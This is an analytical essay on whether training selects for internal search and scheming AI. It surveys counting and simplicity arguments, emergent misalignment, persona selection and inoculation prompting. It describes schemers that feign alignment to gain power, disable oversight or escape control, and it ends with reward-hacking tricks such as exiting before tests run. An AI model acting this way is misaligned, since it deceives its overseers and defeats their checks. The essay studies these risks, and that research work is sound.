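In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair proposes a way to make precise the question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. The working hypothesis is that an agent has three parts: a model of the world that it updates from observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values that ranks those results. The proposal is to run each policy in some class in every environment of another class, keep the policies that perform well and have short descriptions, and determine the minimum agent structure that the remaining policies must have. Altair hopes that this minimum rises as the runs get longer, the required performance gets closer to ideal, and the limit on description length falls toward the length of an agent's description.

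The environments must be varied. If all of them are mazes without loops, a policy that keeps to the left wall always finds the exit without any model or plan. The length limit excludes lookup tables, but a limit that is too low also excludes every good policy. Altair doesn't yet call the idea a conjecture, because nobody has defined the degree of agent structure. Altair would find a disproof as exciting as a proof.

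If a lower bound on agent structure held for every remaining policy, agent structure would be necessary. A weaker question is what share of the posterior has agent structure, when the length limit is replaced with a prior that halves for every extra bit. Suppose a policy receives 20 yes-or-no observations and takes a yes-or-no action after each one, and the tests require a particular action after every history. Suppose also that three policies perform equally well. The first is a complete lookup table, which needs one bit for each of the 2,097,150 possible histories. The second is a 10,000-bit agent that simulates every sequence of 20 actions before it acts, which takes about 21 million steps. The third is a 30,000-bit collection of heuristics that takes 1,000 steps. The lengths of the agent and the heuristics are invented. The table below gives each policy's penalty in bits.

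| Policy | Length only | Length plus log₂ of running time | Length, with a limit of a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 2,097,150 | 2,097,154 | 2,097,150 |
| Agent that simulates every plan | 10,000 | 10,024 | Excluded |
| Heuristics | 30,000 | 30,010 | 30,000 |

The lookup table loses by about two million bits, so its odds against the agent are roughly 1 to 10^628,000. As before, dividing the prior by the running time changes almost nothing, but a fixed limit on running time can change which model is most probable. With a limit of a million steps per action, this agent could look only 15 actions ahead. If that isn't enough to pass the tests, the heuristics get nearly all the probability.

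Lookup tables do much better when the tests are less varied. In 1,000 environments without randomness, a policy encounters at most 20,000 histories, and the rest of its table can contain anything. The tables that are correct on those histories then have a combined prior probability of at least 2^-20,000, which is higher than that of the heuristics but lower than that of the agent. With fewer than 500 environments, it is higher than that of the agent as well. Even when the tables are not the most probable result, an agent may not be either. If the heuristics had been 5,000 bits long, they would have been the most probable in the first two columns too.

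### Whether training favors internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) argues that training could favor models that search internally for good actions. It calls a trained model a mesa-optimizer if the model searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Producing good results isn't enough to qualify, since a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so.

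Their argument from diversity measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Producing a model that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x), and training spreads the rest over the situations. Each situation then gets a total of

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

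Suppose P is 10,000 and each bit of internal search takes 100 bits of training. With 50 situations, training without internal search provides 200 bits for each situation, while using all of P for internal search provides only 100. With 1,000 situations, training without internal search provides only 10 bits for each, and internal search still provides 100. In this example, internal search provides more once there are more than 100 situations. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable simplifications, including that each situation needs a completely different policy. If a good heuristic works in many situations, training only has to find it once, and the advantage of search shrinks.

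They also argue that selection for short descriptions can favor search. A list of the turns through one very long maze might take 10,000 bits, while a program that finds a path through any maze might take 1,000. Selection for short descriptions would then favor the program even if training never used a second maze. They expect a penalty on running time to have the opposite effect, since a model can store heuristics found during training instead of searching. They add that gradient descent must be able to reach a search algorithm in small steps, but much of the algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance.

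*Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, an online reply, objects to the argument from compression. Engineers fix the size of a network and the amount of computation per input before training starts, so a shorter algorithm saves nothing, and computation used for search can't be used for better heuristics. The reply's extreme example of a short but useless program sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. For 20 items, that takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ shuffles on average.

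The simplicity bias that Valle Pérez and colleagues measured concerns the functions that networks compute, not the algorithms inside them, so it can't be used to defend the compression argument. The prior on an algorithm depends on how many parameter settings implement it. Suppose one step of a search needs 5,000 bits of precisely set weights. A network that answers in a single pass needs a separate copy of those weights for each step, as a circuit does, so 20 steps take 100,000 bits. This objection is weaker for language models that write out their reasoning, since they can reuse the same weights.

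*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* grants that training might produce search where there are few regularities to exploit, as in randomly generated mazes. Its claim also covers only processes that evaluate many candidates before choosing one. Something like a thermostat, which compares the current state with a desired one and acts on the difference, could still have a goal.

In the comments, Wentworth rejects this definition and instead defines search as any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a solution. This includes the way people solve hard problems: they mostly use subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and evaluate few complete solutions. The reply does little to show that gradient descent disfavors this kind of search. The objection to exhaustive search still looks sound for networks with tight limits on computation.

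A searching model and a lookup table with the same behavior pass the same tests, so the properties necessary for success can't establish which one training produced. Distinguishing them requires evidence from inside trained networks. Richens and colleagues cite two studies in which agents trained without an explicit world model may have learned to plan. These studies suggest that gradient descent can find planning, but they don't show how often it does.

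### Agents inside the universal prior

Hubinger and colleagues think a mesa-optimizer is more likely to result if the selection process searches for the shortest program that solves a task. Paul Christiano, and later Mark Xu, developed a more extreme version of this concern for Solomonoff's prior over programs (the universal prior). Conditioning this prior on past observations keeps the programs that reproduce them, and the further output of these programs provides the predictions. Christiano and Xu argued that agents inside some of the programs might gain control of those predictions.

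Some short programs simulate whole universes, because simple laws can have complicated results. In some of these universes, intelligent life might evolve and survive for a very long time. The inhabitants could work out that people elsewhere base important decisions on the universal prior. They could also work out which part of their own universe a short program would be likely to read as its output, and write there. If they write an exact copy of those people's past observations, the program passes. From some chosen moment on, they can write whatever predictions would lead those people to act as the inhabitants wish.

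This matters only if such programs hold a large share of the posterior, which depends on their lengths. The program that the users want simulates their own universe and picks out their data from everything that happens in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laws take 500 bits and the location of the data takes 200. The manipulators' universe might take 400 bits, and the place where they write another 50. They can concentrate on data that people use for important decisions, while the users' program has to single out its data from everything else in the universe. If the manipulators divide their influence among 2^100 sets of data, each set takes another 100 bits. Their total is then 550 bits, against 700 for the users' program, so the odds are 2^150 to 1 in favor of the manipulated predictions. By the odds rule, further data that both programs predict correctly leave these odds unchanged.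 With 2^300 sets of data, the manipulators' total is 750 bits, and the odds are 2^50 to 1 in favor of the users' program. Nobody can estimate such lengths accurately enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

One reply is that the universal prior limits the damage. If the correct program is 700 bits long, the total excess loss of the predictions can't be more than 700 bits, however long the sequence. Giving the true outcome a probability of one in a thousand adds about ten bits to the loss, so the manipulators could cause at most about 70 errors of that size. But they can choose when to cause them, and one error in an important decision might be enough.

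Another reply is that the users could weight data by importance themselves, which would make their data easier to locate and remove much of the manipulators' advantage. But the users would have to specify what counts as important, and the manipulators might do this better. Few civilizations may care about other universes, and those that do may want different things. If they pushed the predictions in different directions, their effects might partly cancel.

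For machine learning, the most important reply is that no computer can run the universal prior. Dividing each program's probability by its running time wouldn't necessarily help, since this would also penalize the program that the users want, which simulates a universe too. A strict limit on computation excludes both simulations and leaves only programs that predict the data with less computation. Neural networks have such a limit, and none could simulate the history of a civilization while computing an answer. An agent inside a trained network would have to be much smaller, and training would have to favor it over heuristics that use the same amount of computation.

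## Inferring goals from success

Even if training does produce a model that plans toward a goal, its success in training may not show which goal that is. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a gold coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right, not to get the coin. Both goals earned the same reward in training, just as the stamp and the signature gave the same labels, but they lead to different behavior when the coin is moved.

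More varied training can't separate every pair of goals this way. Hubinger's main concern is a model that has a long-term goal of its own, understands that it is in training, and does what the developers want so that they will keep it. He borrows Ajeya Cotra's analogy of a child who inherits a large business and must choose someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, some only want to keep the child happy, and some are schemers who want the business for their own purposes. A clever schemer gives the same answers as an honest candidate, whatever the child asks. A test that the schemer mistakes for a real opportunity could still expose it. But if the model passes every test, the odds rule applies however much data the developers add, and the prior determines how likely a schemer is relative to a model that wants what the developers want.

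### The counting argument

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks what to expect from a model that pursues goals, understands its own training and earns high reward. He calls it a schemer if it performs well in training as a way to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. An episode is the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well. The strict counting argument then has four steps:

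1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, because performing well now helps it pursue that goal later.
3. So more schemers than non-schemers earn high reward.
4. Other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

The second step assumes that performing well is a good way to gain power, which Carlsmith doubts. Training might keep changing a schemer's goal even while it performs well. A schemer behaves the same whatever its goal is, so the reward doesn't keep the goal fixed. An escape from human control might also be unlikely to succeed, or come too late to matter for the goal. Some schemers might not mind their goals changing, for example if they wanted AIs to have power. But that is a more specific goal, so relying on it weakens the claim that almost any goal would lead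 to scheming.

The fourth step needs a weight for each goal. When N schemer goals and M other goals earn high reward, the probability of a schemer is N/(N + M) only if all the goals are equally probable.

Carlsmith prefers a hazy version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer with high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think that training avoids them. He admits that this is "not especially principled". It supports only a credence, whereas the strict version predicts a frequency over training runs. Carlsmith's credence is about 25% for a somewhat better than human-level model trained by current methods on varied, long tasks.

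### The simplicity version

Hubinger gives each goal a weight based on its description length. He assumes low path dependence and training varied enough that a model succeeds only if it fully understands what the developers want. He treats a model as having three parts: a world model, a procedure for finding good plans, and an objective. Every successful model needs much the same world model and planning procedure, so the difference in length comes from the objective.

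Hubinger compares three kinds of successful model to three people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, and Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics but is afraid of hell. A model like Christ has to contain the whole training objective. A model like Luther needs only a pointer that picks out exactly the right part of its world model. A model like Pascal can have any long-term objective, so it can have the simplest one. As the developers' objective gets more complex, the first two kinds get longer and the third doesn't. Hubinger concludes that a simplicity bias eventually favors deception. He claims that this conclusion will carry over to real models, but not that they will divide neatly into three parts.

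Speed counts against the schemer, because it has to work out each time that doing what the developers want best serves its own goal. Hubinger expects this to matter less than simplicity. He cites an experiment with translation networks of different sizes, in which the smallest networks that could fit the training data generalized worst. However, a smaller network does less computation and also has fewer parameters to describe, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate speed from simplicity. Carlsmith guesses the opposite, that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. He points out that schemers and non-schemers both need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward. A schemer can therefore be simpler only in the part that connects one of these concepts to its motives.

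Hubinger reaches the same conclusion for high path dependence. In that case, he expects SGD to turn whatever the model cared about early in training into a long-term goal, because this small change immediately gives very good performance. Carlsmith questions whether SGD could make the change in steps that each improve the reward.

### The same reasoning applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the strict argument would also imply, falsely, that SGD should return a network that overfits. More networks overfit than generalize, because a network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything outside its training set.

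Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions get every training problem right. A function picked uniformly at random from these has roughly a one in 10^185,000,000 chance of getting even half of the other problems right, but the trained network did generalize. This counting argument also implies that larger networks should do worse, since they can express more functions, but they report that wider networks usually generalize better.

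SGD can also reach networks that overfit badly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment with poisoned networks, like those that Scherlis and Belrose trained. These networks had nearly perfect training accuracy, but their test accuracy was below 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Many were close in parameter space to the network that ordinary SGD found, which had a test accuracy of 98.5%.

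Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument fails in the same way, because a network could also overfit in many ways. They parody the simplicity argument by arguing that a network that overfits can output a constant on every new input, and that a constant is simpler than the correct sums. This parody is weaker than the others because, as Carlsmith replied, a function that fits the training data and then switches to a constant has to treat the training inputs as exceptions, which isn't intuitively simple. After rejecting all these arguments, Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%.

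### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope argue that the counting arguments are wrong to rely on the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. The probabilities then depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, if the only two outcomes are that an event happens or doesn't, every event has a probability of 50%.

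Bertrand's paradox shows that the problem remains even when every division looks sensible. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle, which is a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. If the circle has radius 1, the chord is longer exactly when it passes within 1/2 of the center.

| What is uniformly random | When the chord is longer | Probability |
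|---|---|---|
| The positions of its two ends on the circle | The second end falls on the third of the circle opposite the first | 1/3 |
| Its distance from the center | The distance is below 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The position of its midpoint in the disk | The midpoint falls in a circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

All three methods draw a chord "at random", so the question has no answer until someone specifies the method. For the single unit that checked for signatures and stamps, the answer likewise depended on whether the prior was uniform over functions or over parameters. The share of schemers among successful models could also vary greatly depending on whether one counts goals, functions, programs or parameter settings.

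Unlike the puzzle, neural networks come with a specified probability distribution, because engineers choose how to draw the initial parameters. Given a precise definition of a schemer, schemers that fit the training data have a definite probability under that distribution. But no one knows how to calculate this probability, and counting goals is not a way to estimate it.

One could still try to defend counting goals with a proposal by the philosopher Michael Huemer, which Belrose and Pope discuss. Huemer would allow indifference only over variables that explain the others. If a model had a separate slot for its goal, and the contents of the slot explained its behavior, it might be legitimate to count goals but not behaviors. The argument for scheming could then survive even if the one for overfitting failed. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce such a slot, because a model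 that could pursue any goal equally well would have to keep a lot of information that is useless for its actual task. They see a goal as mostly a summary of how a model behaves.

They add that even an explicit internal objective may not describe what a system does. In their example, a hospital planner asks a language model for many surgical plans, has a classifier score each one for the risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. With enough plans to choose from, it would probably pick one that fools the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They see no reason to expect it to pick a plan to blackmail the hospital's administrators. Carlsmith answers that some goals do explain behavior. He buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there and knows that the ticket will help. He argues that a model that reasoned this deliberately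 about its goals would have them in a strong enough sense to scheme.

### Replies to the overfitting objection

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He accepts that a count of functions would predict overfitting, and thinks one should count algorithms instead. Suppose, with invented lengths, that some data points lie on a straight line, a 50-bit program computes the line, and a program needs 200 bits to memorize the points. If the programs consist of random bits, the line has a probability of 2^(−50). The memorizing program can do anything on other inputs, and k further bits let it choose among 2^k behaviors. But each choice also uses up k bits, so the total probability is

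$$2^k \times 2^{-(200+k)} = 2^{-200}$$

The freedom to do anything elsewhere adds nothing, and the line is favored by a factor of 2^150. This way of counting correctly predicts that the learner generalizes.

A later comment on Belrose and Pope's essay applies the same idea to goals. Suppose a planning program contains the words "the goal is", followed by k bits that name a goal. Specifying one particular goal, such as helpfulness, fixes all k bits. If the bits are random instead, the program has a random goal, but if it understands its training, it will probably scheme and still give the right answers. Nearly all programs with random goals therefore pass training, so the odds against helpfulness are close to 2^k to 1, and counting goals becomes the same argument as comparing description lengths.

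This also explains how the overfitting argument could fail while the scheming argument holds. A program that memorizes has to store the training answers, and each one adds bits to its length. A schemer stores none of them, because it works out what the developers want from its knowledge of the world. But the explanation applies only to models that can already plan and that understand their training. The same commenter says that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if this kind of scheming isn't a realistic possibility.

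Critics answered that neural networks are not random strings of bits. Whether more parameter settings lead to scheming than don't is an empirical question, and the answer could easily be no, even if it seems obvious that more goals do. Hubinger accepted counting parameter settings in principle, but he didn't think anyone understands them well enough to do it effectively.

In reply, Carlsmith defends the hazy argument with an analogy. Bob went to a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we don't know his tastes, it would be strange to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that Bob also went golfing last week, although the town has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting would have predicted the wrong activity, but that gives us little reason to change our minds about the restaurant.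 Similarly, the fact that SGD avoids overfitting is evidence against scheming only if the preference behind it also disfavors schemers. An obvious candidate is a preference for simplicity, which might favor them. Carlsmith adds that direct evidence about what SGD favors would quickly outweigh any count, and that he would give counting arguments less attention if such evidence existed.

### How many goals and how many bits

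A short calculation shows what would settle the matter. Suppose M unintended goals meet the success criterion as well as the intended one, and each takes k more bits to describe. If every extra bit halves the prior probability, the combined odds against the intended goal are

$$M \times 2^{-k}$$

For a thousand unintended goals, the result depends heavily on k.

| Extra bits for each unintended goal | Odds of unintended to intended | Probability of the intended goal |
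|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 31 to 1 | 3% |
| 10 | About even | 51% |
| 20 | 1 to 1,049 | 99.9% |

The strict counting argument assumes that unintended goals need zero extra bits. At five extra bits, each unintended goal is 32 times less probable than the intended one, but together they still dominate. At 20, their combined weight is about a thousandth of the intended goal's. The odds are even when the number of extra bits, k, equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of unintended goals, M, so doubling M raises that point by only one bit.

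In reality some goals would need more bits than others, and the balance depends on how fast the number of goals grows with the number of bits. If 2^k unintended goals need k bits more than the intended goal, for each k from 1 up, then each level has as much total weight as the intended goal, and 20 levels outweigh it 20 to 1. If each level has only 2^(k/2) goals, all the levels together outweigh it by at most about 2.4 to 1.

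The coin experiment is some evidence that odd goals have low prior probability. A reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay notes that the agent learned to get the coin once the researchers had moved it in a couple of percent of the training episodes. The agent learned none of the astronomically many strange rules that would also have fitted those episodes. But it was far too simple to reason about its own training, so the result is only weak evidence about the prior probability of a schemer's goal.

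For a schemer, k could be negative, as Hubinger's argument implies. Suppose a model has a million concepts and its goal is a pointer to one of them. Picking out a particular concept takes about 20 bits. If the intended goal needs those 20 bits and nearly any other concept would make the model a schemer, the odds are about a million to one in favor of scheming. But Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for Pythia 31M works out to nearly 40 bits per parameter. At that rate, a schemer that needed one more precisely set parameter for its extra reasoning would lose the whole advantage. An honest model could just as easily need a few more parameters to get its pointer exactly right.

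The dispute is therefore about description lengths in real networks, which nobody has measured. Hubinger frames the problem as how many bits of selection developers have to supply to make an honest model as probable as a deceptive one. He thinks ten bits would be manageable and 10,000 might require fundamentally different training, but he doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

### Whether almost any prior would do

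In May 2026, participants in an online exchange discussed a way around this ignorance. One argued that there are many ways to spread probability over possible minds, but almost none of them give a large share to minds that value human happiness. Making such minds probable would require building very specific information into the prior. The critic replied that this is a counting argument about counting arguments, because "almost none" requires a distribution over priors, and the choice of that distribution is open to the same objection.

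The first participant then specified the space as all possible weights of an enormous transformer at a fixed numerical precision. Some fraction of these settings would presumably produce a superintelligence, and only a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly to people. The critic thought this a more reasonable place to start, but offered a comparison from biology. Of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any produce one with legs, because most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Yet it isn't hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces legs.

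The comparison with natural selection works for unintended goals that affect behavior in training. Legs help an animal survive, so selection removes legless blobs, and training can likewise remove bad goals that lead to low reward. But a successful schemer by definition earns as much reward as an honest model, so selection on reward can't remove it. Whether training produces a schemer or an honest model then depends on the prior and the course of training.

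By the end, the critic agreed that counting provides some evidence, and the other participant agreed that the answer depends almost entirely on how training changes the distribution. For illustration, the latter gave a random superintelligent network a one in 10^9,999 chance of being friendly, but put the chance at about 20% after pre-training and perhaps 50% after post-training. The participant said these were the first numbers that came to mind. With numbers like these, the count over random networks hardly affects the final answer.

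### The behavioral selection model

All these arguments assume that the intended goal earns as much reward as its rivals. In practice, reward is often flawed, so a model can sometimes score higher by doing something the developers didn't want. The behavioral selection model, which researchers at the AI safety organization Redwood Research proposed in December 2025, therefore starts with what training favors and then turns to the prior.

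Selection acts on cognitive patterns, which are things inside a model, such as drives or habits of reasoning, that influence what the model does. One network can contain many patterns, and training changes how much influence each has. As with the polite and curt replies, a pattern's share of influence within one network is not the same as how often it appears across training runs.

One can work out which patterns training favors by drawing a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects. In a simple graph for a model that writes software, a pattern might lead the model to write code that passes the tests and earns a reward. Training then strengthens the pattern, so it has influence after the developers deploy the model. That influence may bring long-term power. A pattern is fit to the extent that the actions it produces in training cause it to have influence in deployment.

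Patterns that want different things along this chain can be equally fit.

| Pattern | What it wants | Why it does well in training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Reward, or influence in deployment for its own sake | It aims directly at what training selects for, or at something close to it |
| Schemer | Almost any long-term goal | It needs influence in deployment to pursue that goal |
| Mixture of drives | Many things that usually lead to reward, such as passing tests and pleasing users | Training has tuned the drives so that together they produce the best-rewarded behavior |

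If a faulty test accepts a trick, all three will use the trick. A pattern whose only goal is to write good code won't, so it is less fit. Suppose the trick always earns the reward, honest work earns it 99% of the time, and each round of training multiplies a pattern's influence by its success rate, as repeated success conditioning does for actions. After about 690 rounds, the honest pattern's influence would fall by a factor of 1,000 relative to the patterns that use the trick, which would cancel a prior advantage of ten bits. A small flaw in the reward can therefore matter as much as the differences in simplicity that the counting arguments are about.

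One of the model's authors explained in a 2026 clarification that patterns that behave identically in training are worth distinguishing because they can behave differently in deployment. All three kinds of pattern would exploit flaws in tests, which developers often see models do. In deployment, a competent reward-seeker would look for new ways to get what it wants, which might include manipulating people. A schemer would try to disable oversight or take power if it saw a chance. A mixture of drives is less likely to pursue an unprecedented strategy competently, because its drives were tuned for the situations in training. Similarly, curiosity, a taste for risk and a desire for children were all useful to some of our ancestors, but today they lead people to very different lives.

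Fitness doesn't distinguish these three, so in this model the choice between them depends on a prior over cognitive patterns. The arguments about simplicity and speed apply here too, but they don't all favor the same pattern. A schemer's goal can be simple, but its reasoning takes extra computation. A mixture might need less reasoning but takes longer to describe because it has many parts. Hubinger thinks models are unlikely to care about reward literally because, although it sounds simple, it is hard to specify in terms of the things a model knows about. It could mean the output of a formula, a value stored in a computer, or a person's approval.

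The clarification also lists causes that the model leaves out. An AI might change its motivations by reflecting on them, and the author thinks this could be the dominant influence. Much of human motivation comes from culture rather than from selection in the ancestral environment, and something similar could happen among AIs as their memory improves and they communicate more with copies of themselves. Their goals could then change after deployment, when the developers' success criterion no longer applies.

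## Treating post-training as conditioning of a pretrained model

Post-training starts with a network that has already learned to predict an enormous amount of text, whereas in the arguments about schemers, goals are mostly compared as if training began with random parameters. To predict a novel or an argument on a forum, the network has to predict what each speaker would say next, so it can write in the voice of a nurse, a con man or a fictional robot. The prior for post-training therefore covers the characters this network can produce, and each training example is evidence about which of them is speaking.

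*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out this view and calls the characters personas. In this account, an AI assistant continues a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and pre-training leaves open what the Assistant is like. In the formal version, the possible characters (helpful, rude, manipulative and so on) are hypotheses. Training on an input x and an output y raises the probability of characters who would answer x with y and lowers the probability of the others. The result is a posterior distribution over Assistants, which the text of a conversation can condition further. For example, a prompt filled with invented dialogues in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests provides overwhelming evidence that it will comply with the next one.

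Like the shares of polite and curt replies under RLHF, this distribution belongs to a single network and doesn't give frequencies across training runs.

There is some direct evidence that post-training builds on what a model learned in pre-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Directions extracted early in pre-training still steer the same traits in the finished assistant.

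### One training example

Suppose the Assistant is either careless or careful, with prior odds of 1:99. When nobody asks for insecure code, the careless character writes it half the time and the careful one does so once in a thousand times. The likelihood ratio is 500, so one example of insecure code changes the odds to

$$\frac{1}{99}\times\frac{0.5}{0.001} = \frac{500}{99}\approx 5$$

If the prompt asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, both characters comply and the example is no evidence either way.

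| Training example | Careless writes it | Careful writes it | Odds of careless to careful afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, not requested | 50% | 0.1% | About 5:1 |
| Insecure code, requested | 100% | 100% | 1:99 |
| Secure code | 50% | 99.9% | About 1:198 |

The update also changes behavior unrelated to code. If the careless character gives dangerous medical advice 30% of the time and the careful one 1%, the model's overall rate rises from 1.3% to 25% after one insecure program.

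A third character, a saboteur, might write insecure code on purpose. If the saboteur also does this half the time, the example raises the probabilities of the saboteur and the careless character by the same factor, so the odds between them stay as they were after pre-training. Predicting how bad the resulting Assistant will be therefore requires knowing those odds as well as knowing that the code was bad.

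### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a small dataset of 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

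Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that the effect also occurs outside code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Every set of incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned on 44 test prompts, while the correct answers did not. After training on incorrect answers about car maintenance, the model listed robbing a bank among ways to make money quickly.

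Conditioning predicts this, because someone who gives harmful advice about cars is more likely than average to give harmful advice about money. It also predicts the effect of the security course. Marks and colleagues cite a case that involves no malice. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by giving 38 as the number of US states.

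Wang and colleagues also analyzed GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into simpler features. They narrowed 2.1 million features to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it to the original model's activity caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed misalignment.

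A rival explanation is that broad misalignment is a by-product of optimization, because some of the parameters that fine-tuning changes to help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behavior. Nadaf calls this the accumulation account and tested it against the inference account, in which the model treats bad data as evidence about their author. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical text after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious, and recorded the difference in internal activity. The differences in four unrelated fields overlapped far more than expected by chance. Removing the shared directions from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the shared directions to a model without fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned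 answers.

So the link between fields existed before the fine-tuning, as the inference account requires. But removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior, so the result doesn't isolate the part that generalizes. The comparison that matters most for conditioning went against it. Nadaf's models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time when trained on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time when trained on the educational version. The first training step pushed about 7% harder toward misalignment with the insecure version than with the educational one, but a step on harmless conversations pushed harder than either. These results come from one model, and its misalignment was weak in this comparison.

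Two studies of fine-tuning on prose seem to conflict. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most activated misalignment features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did. *Story Imprinting* (2026), however, reports that fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters can pass the characters' traits to the Assistant, even though the stories contain no direct evidence about the Assistant.

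Conditioning can accommodate both results if a story is evidence about a type of person. The model learns nothing new about villains, or about the Assistant, from a villain who does evil. If friendly, helpful people in stories keep talking about crows, the model can learn that such people do this, and the Assistant is friendly and helpful. But this kind of learning changes what a character does, as well as which character the model selects.

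Fine-tuning may also damage the characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares questionnaire answers from models playing various roles before and after harmful fine-tuning, and argues that the models partly lose the ability to represent different characters in a nuanced way. A posterior over intact characters wouldn't predict this loss. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be.

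### Inoculation prompting

If insecure code is evidence of bad character only when nobody asked for it, developers should be able to remove the evidence by requesting insecure code in the training prompt. This technique is called inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried it on a harmless trait. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer math questions in Spanish and in capital letters, putting the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example. When tested without the instruction, the model answered new questions in English but still often in capitals.

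They then used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One had insecure code, one had examples of cheating on tasks, and one had only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The prompt greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, but the models still learned the narrow behavior. For insecure code, a prompt that mentioned the subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention them had no effect.

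Tan and colleagues attribute this to the prompt making the training text less surprising. A language model's loss on a text with probability p is −log p, and the resulting push on that text's score is proportional to 1 − p. If the prompt raises the probability of Spanish from 1% to 90%, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so training pushes the model much less to change its behavior everywhere. This explanation doesn't rely on characters. In another 2025 paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues similarly hypothesize that a prompt works better the more strongly it elicits the unwanted behavior.

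The two explanations usually make the same predictions, because a prompt that makes a behavior likely also makes it poor evidence of character. An experiment could separate them with two prompts that make insecure code equally likely but imply different things about its author, such as one that mentions a security lesson and one that mentions a grudge against the customer. The surprise account predicts that both prompts protect equally well, but the conditioning account predicts that protection depends on how the model expects each author to behave without the prompt.

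Inoculation has a serious weakness that conditioning can explain. If every bad example comes with a certain kind of prompt, a character who is malicious only after such prompts fits the data as well as one who follows instructions, so by the odds rule training leaves the odds between them unchanged. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes misalignment that standard tests miss but harmless prompts resembling the inoculation prompt bring out. In a result they call mysterious, Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code" could make inoculated models broadly misaligned, although it had never appeared in training and doesn't ask for such behavior.

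### Learned reward hacking

Datasets of insecure code and bad advice are artificial. A more realistic source of bad evidence is reward hacking, where a model earns reward through a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by checking for the test inputs and printing the expected outputs. The prompt hinted at both tricks.

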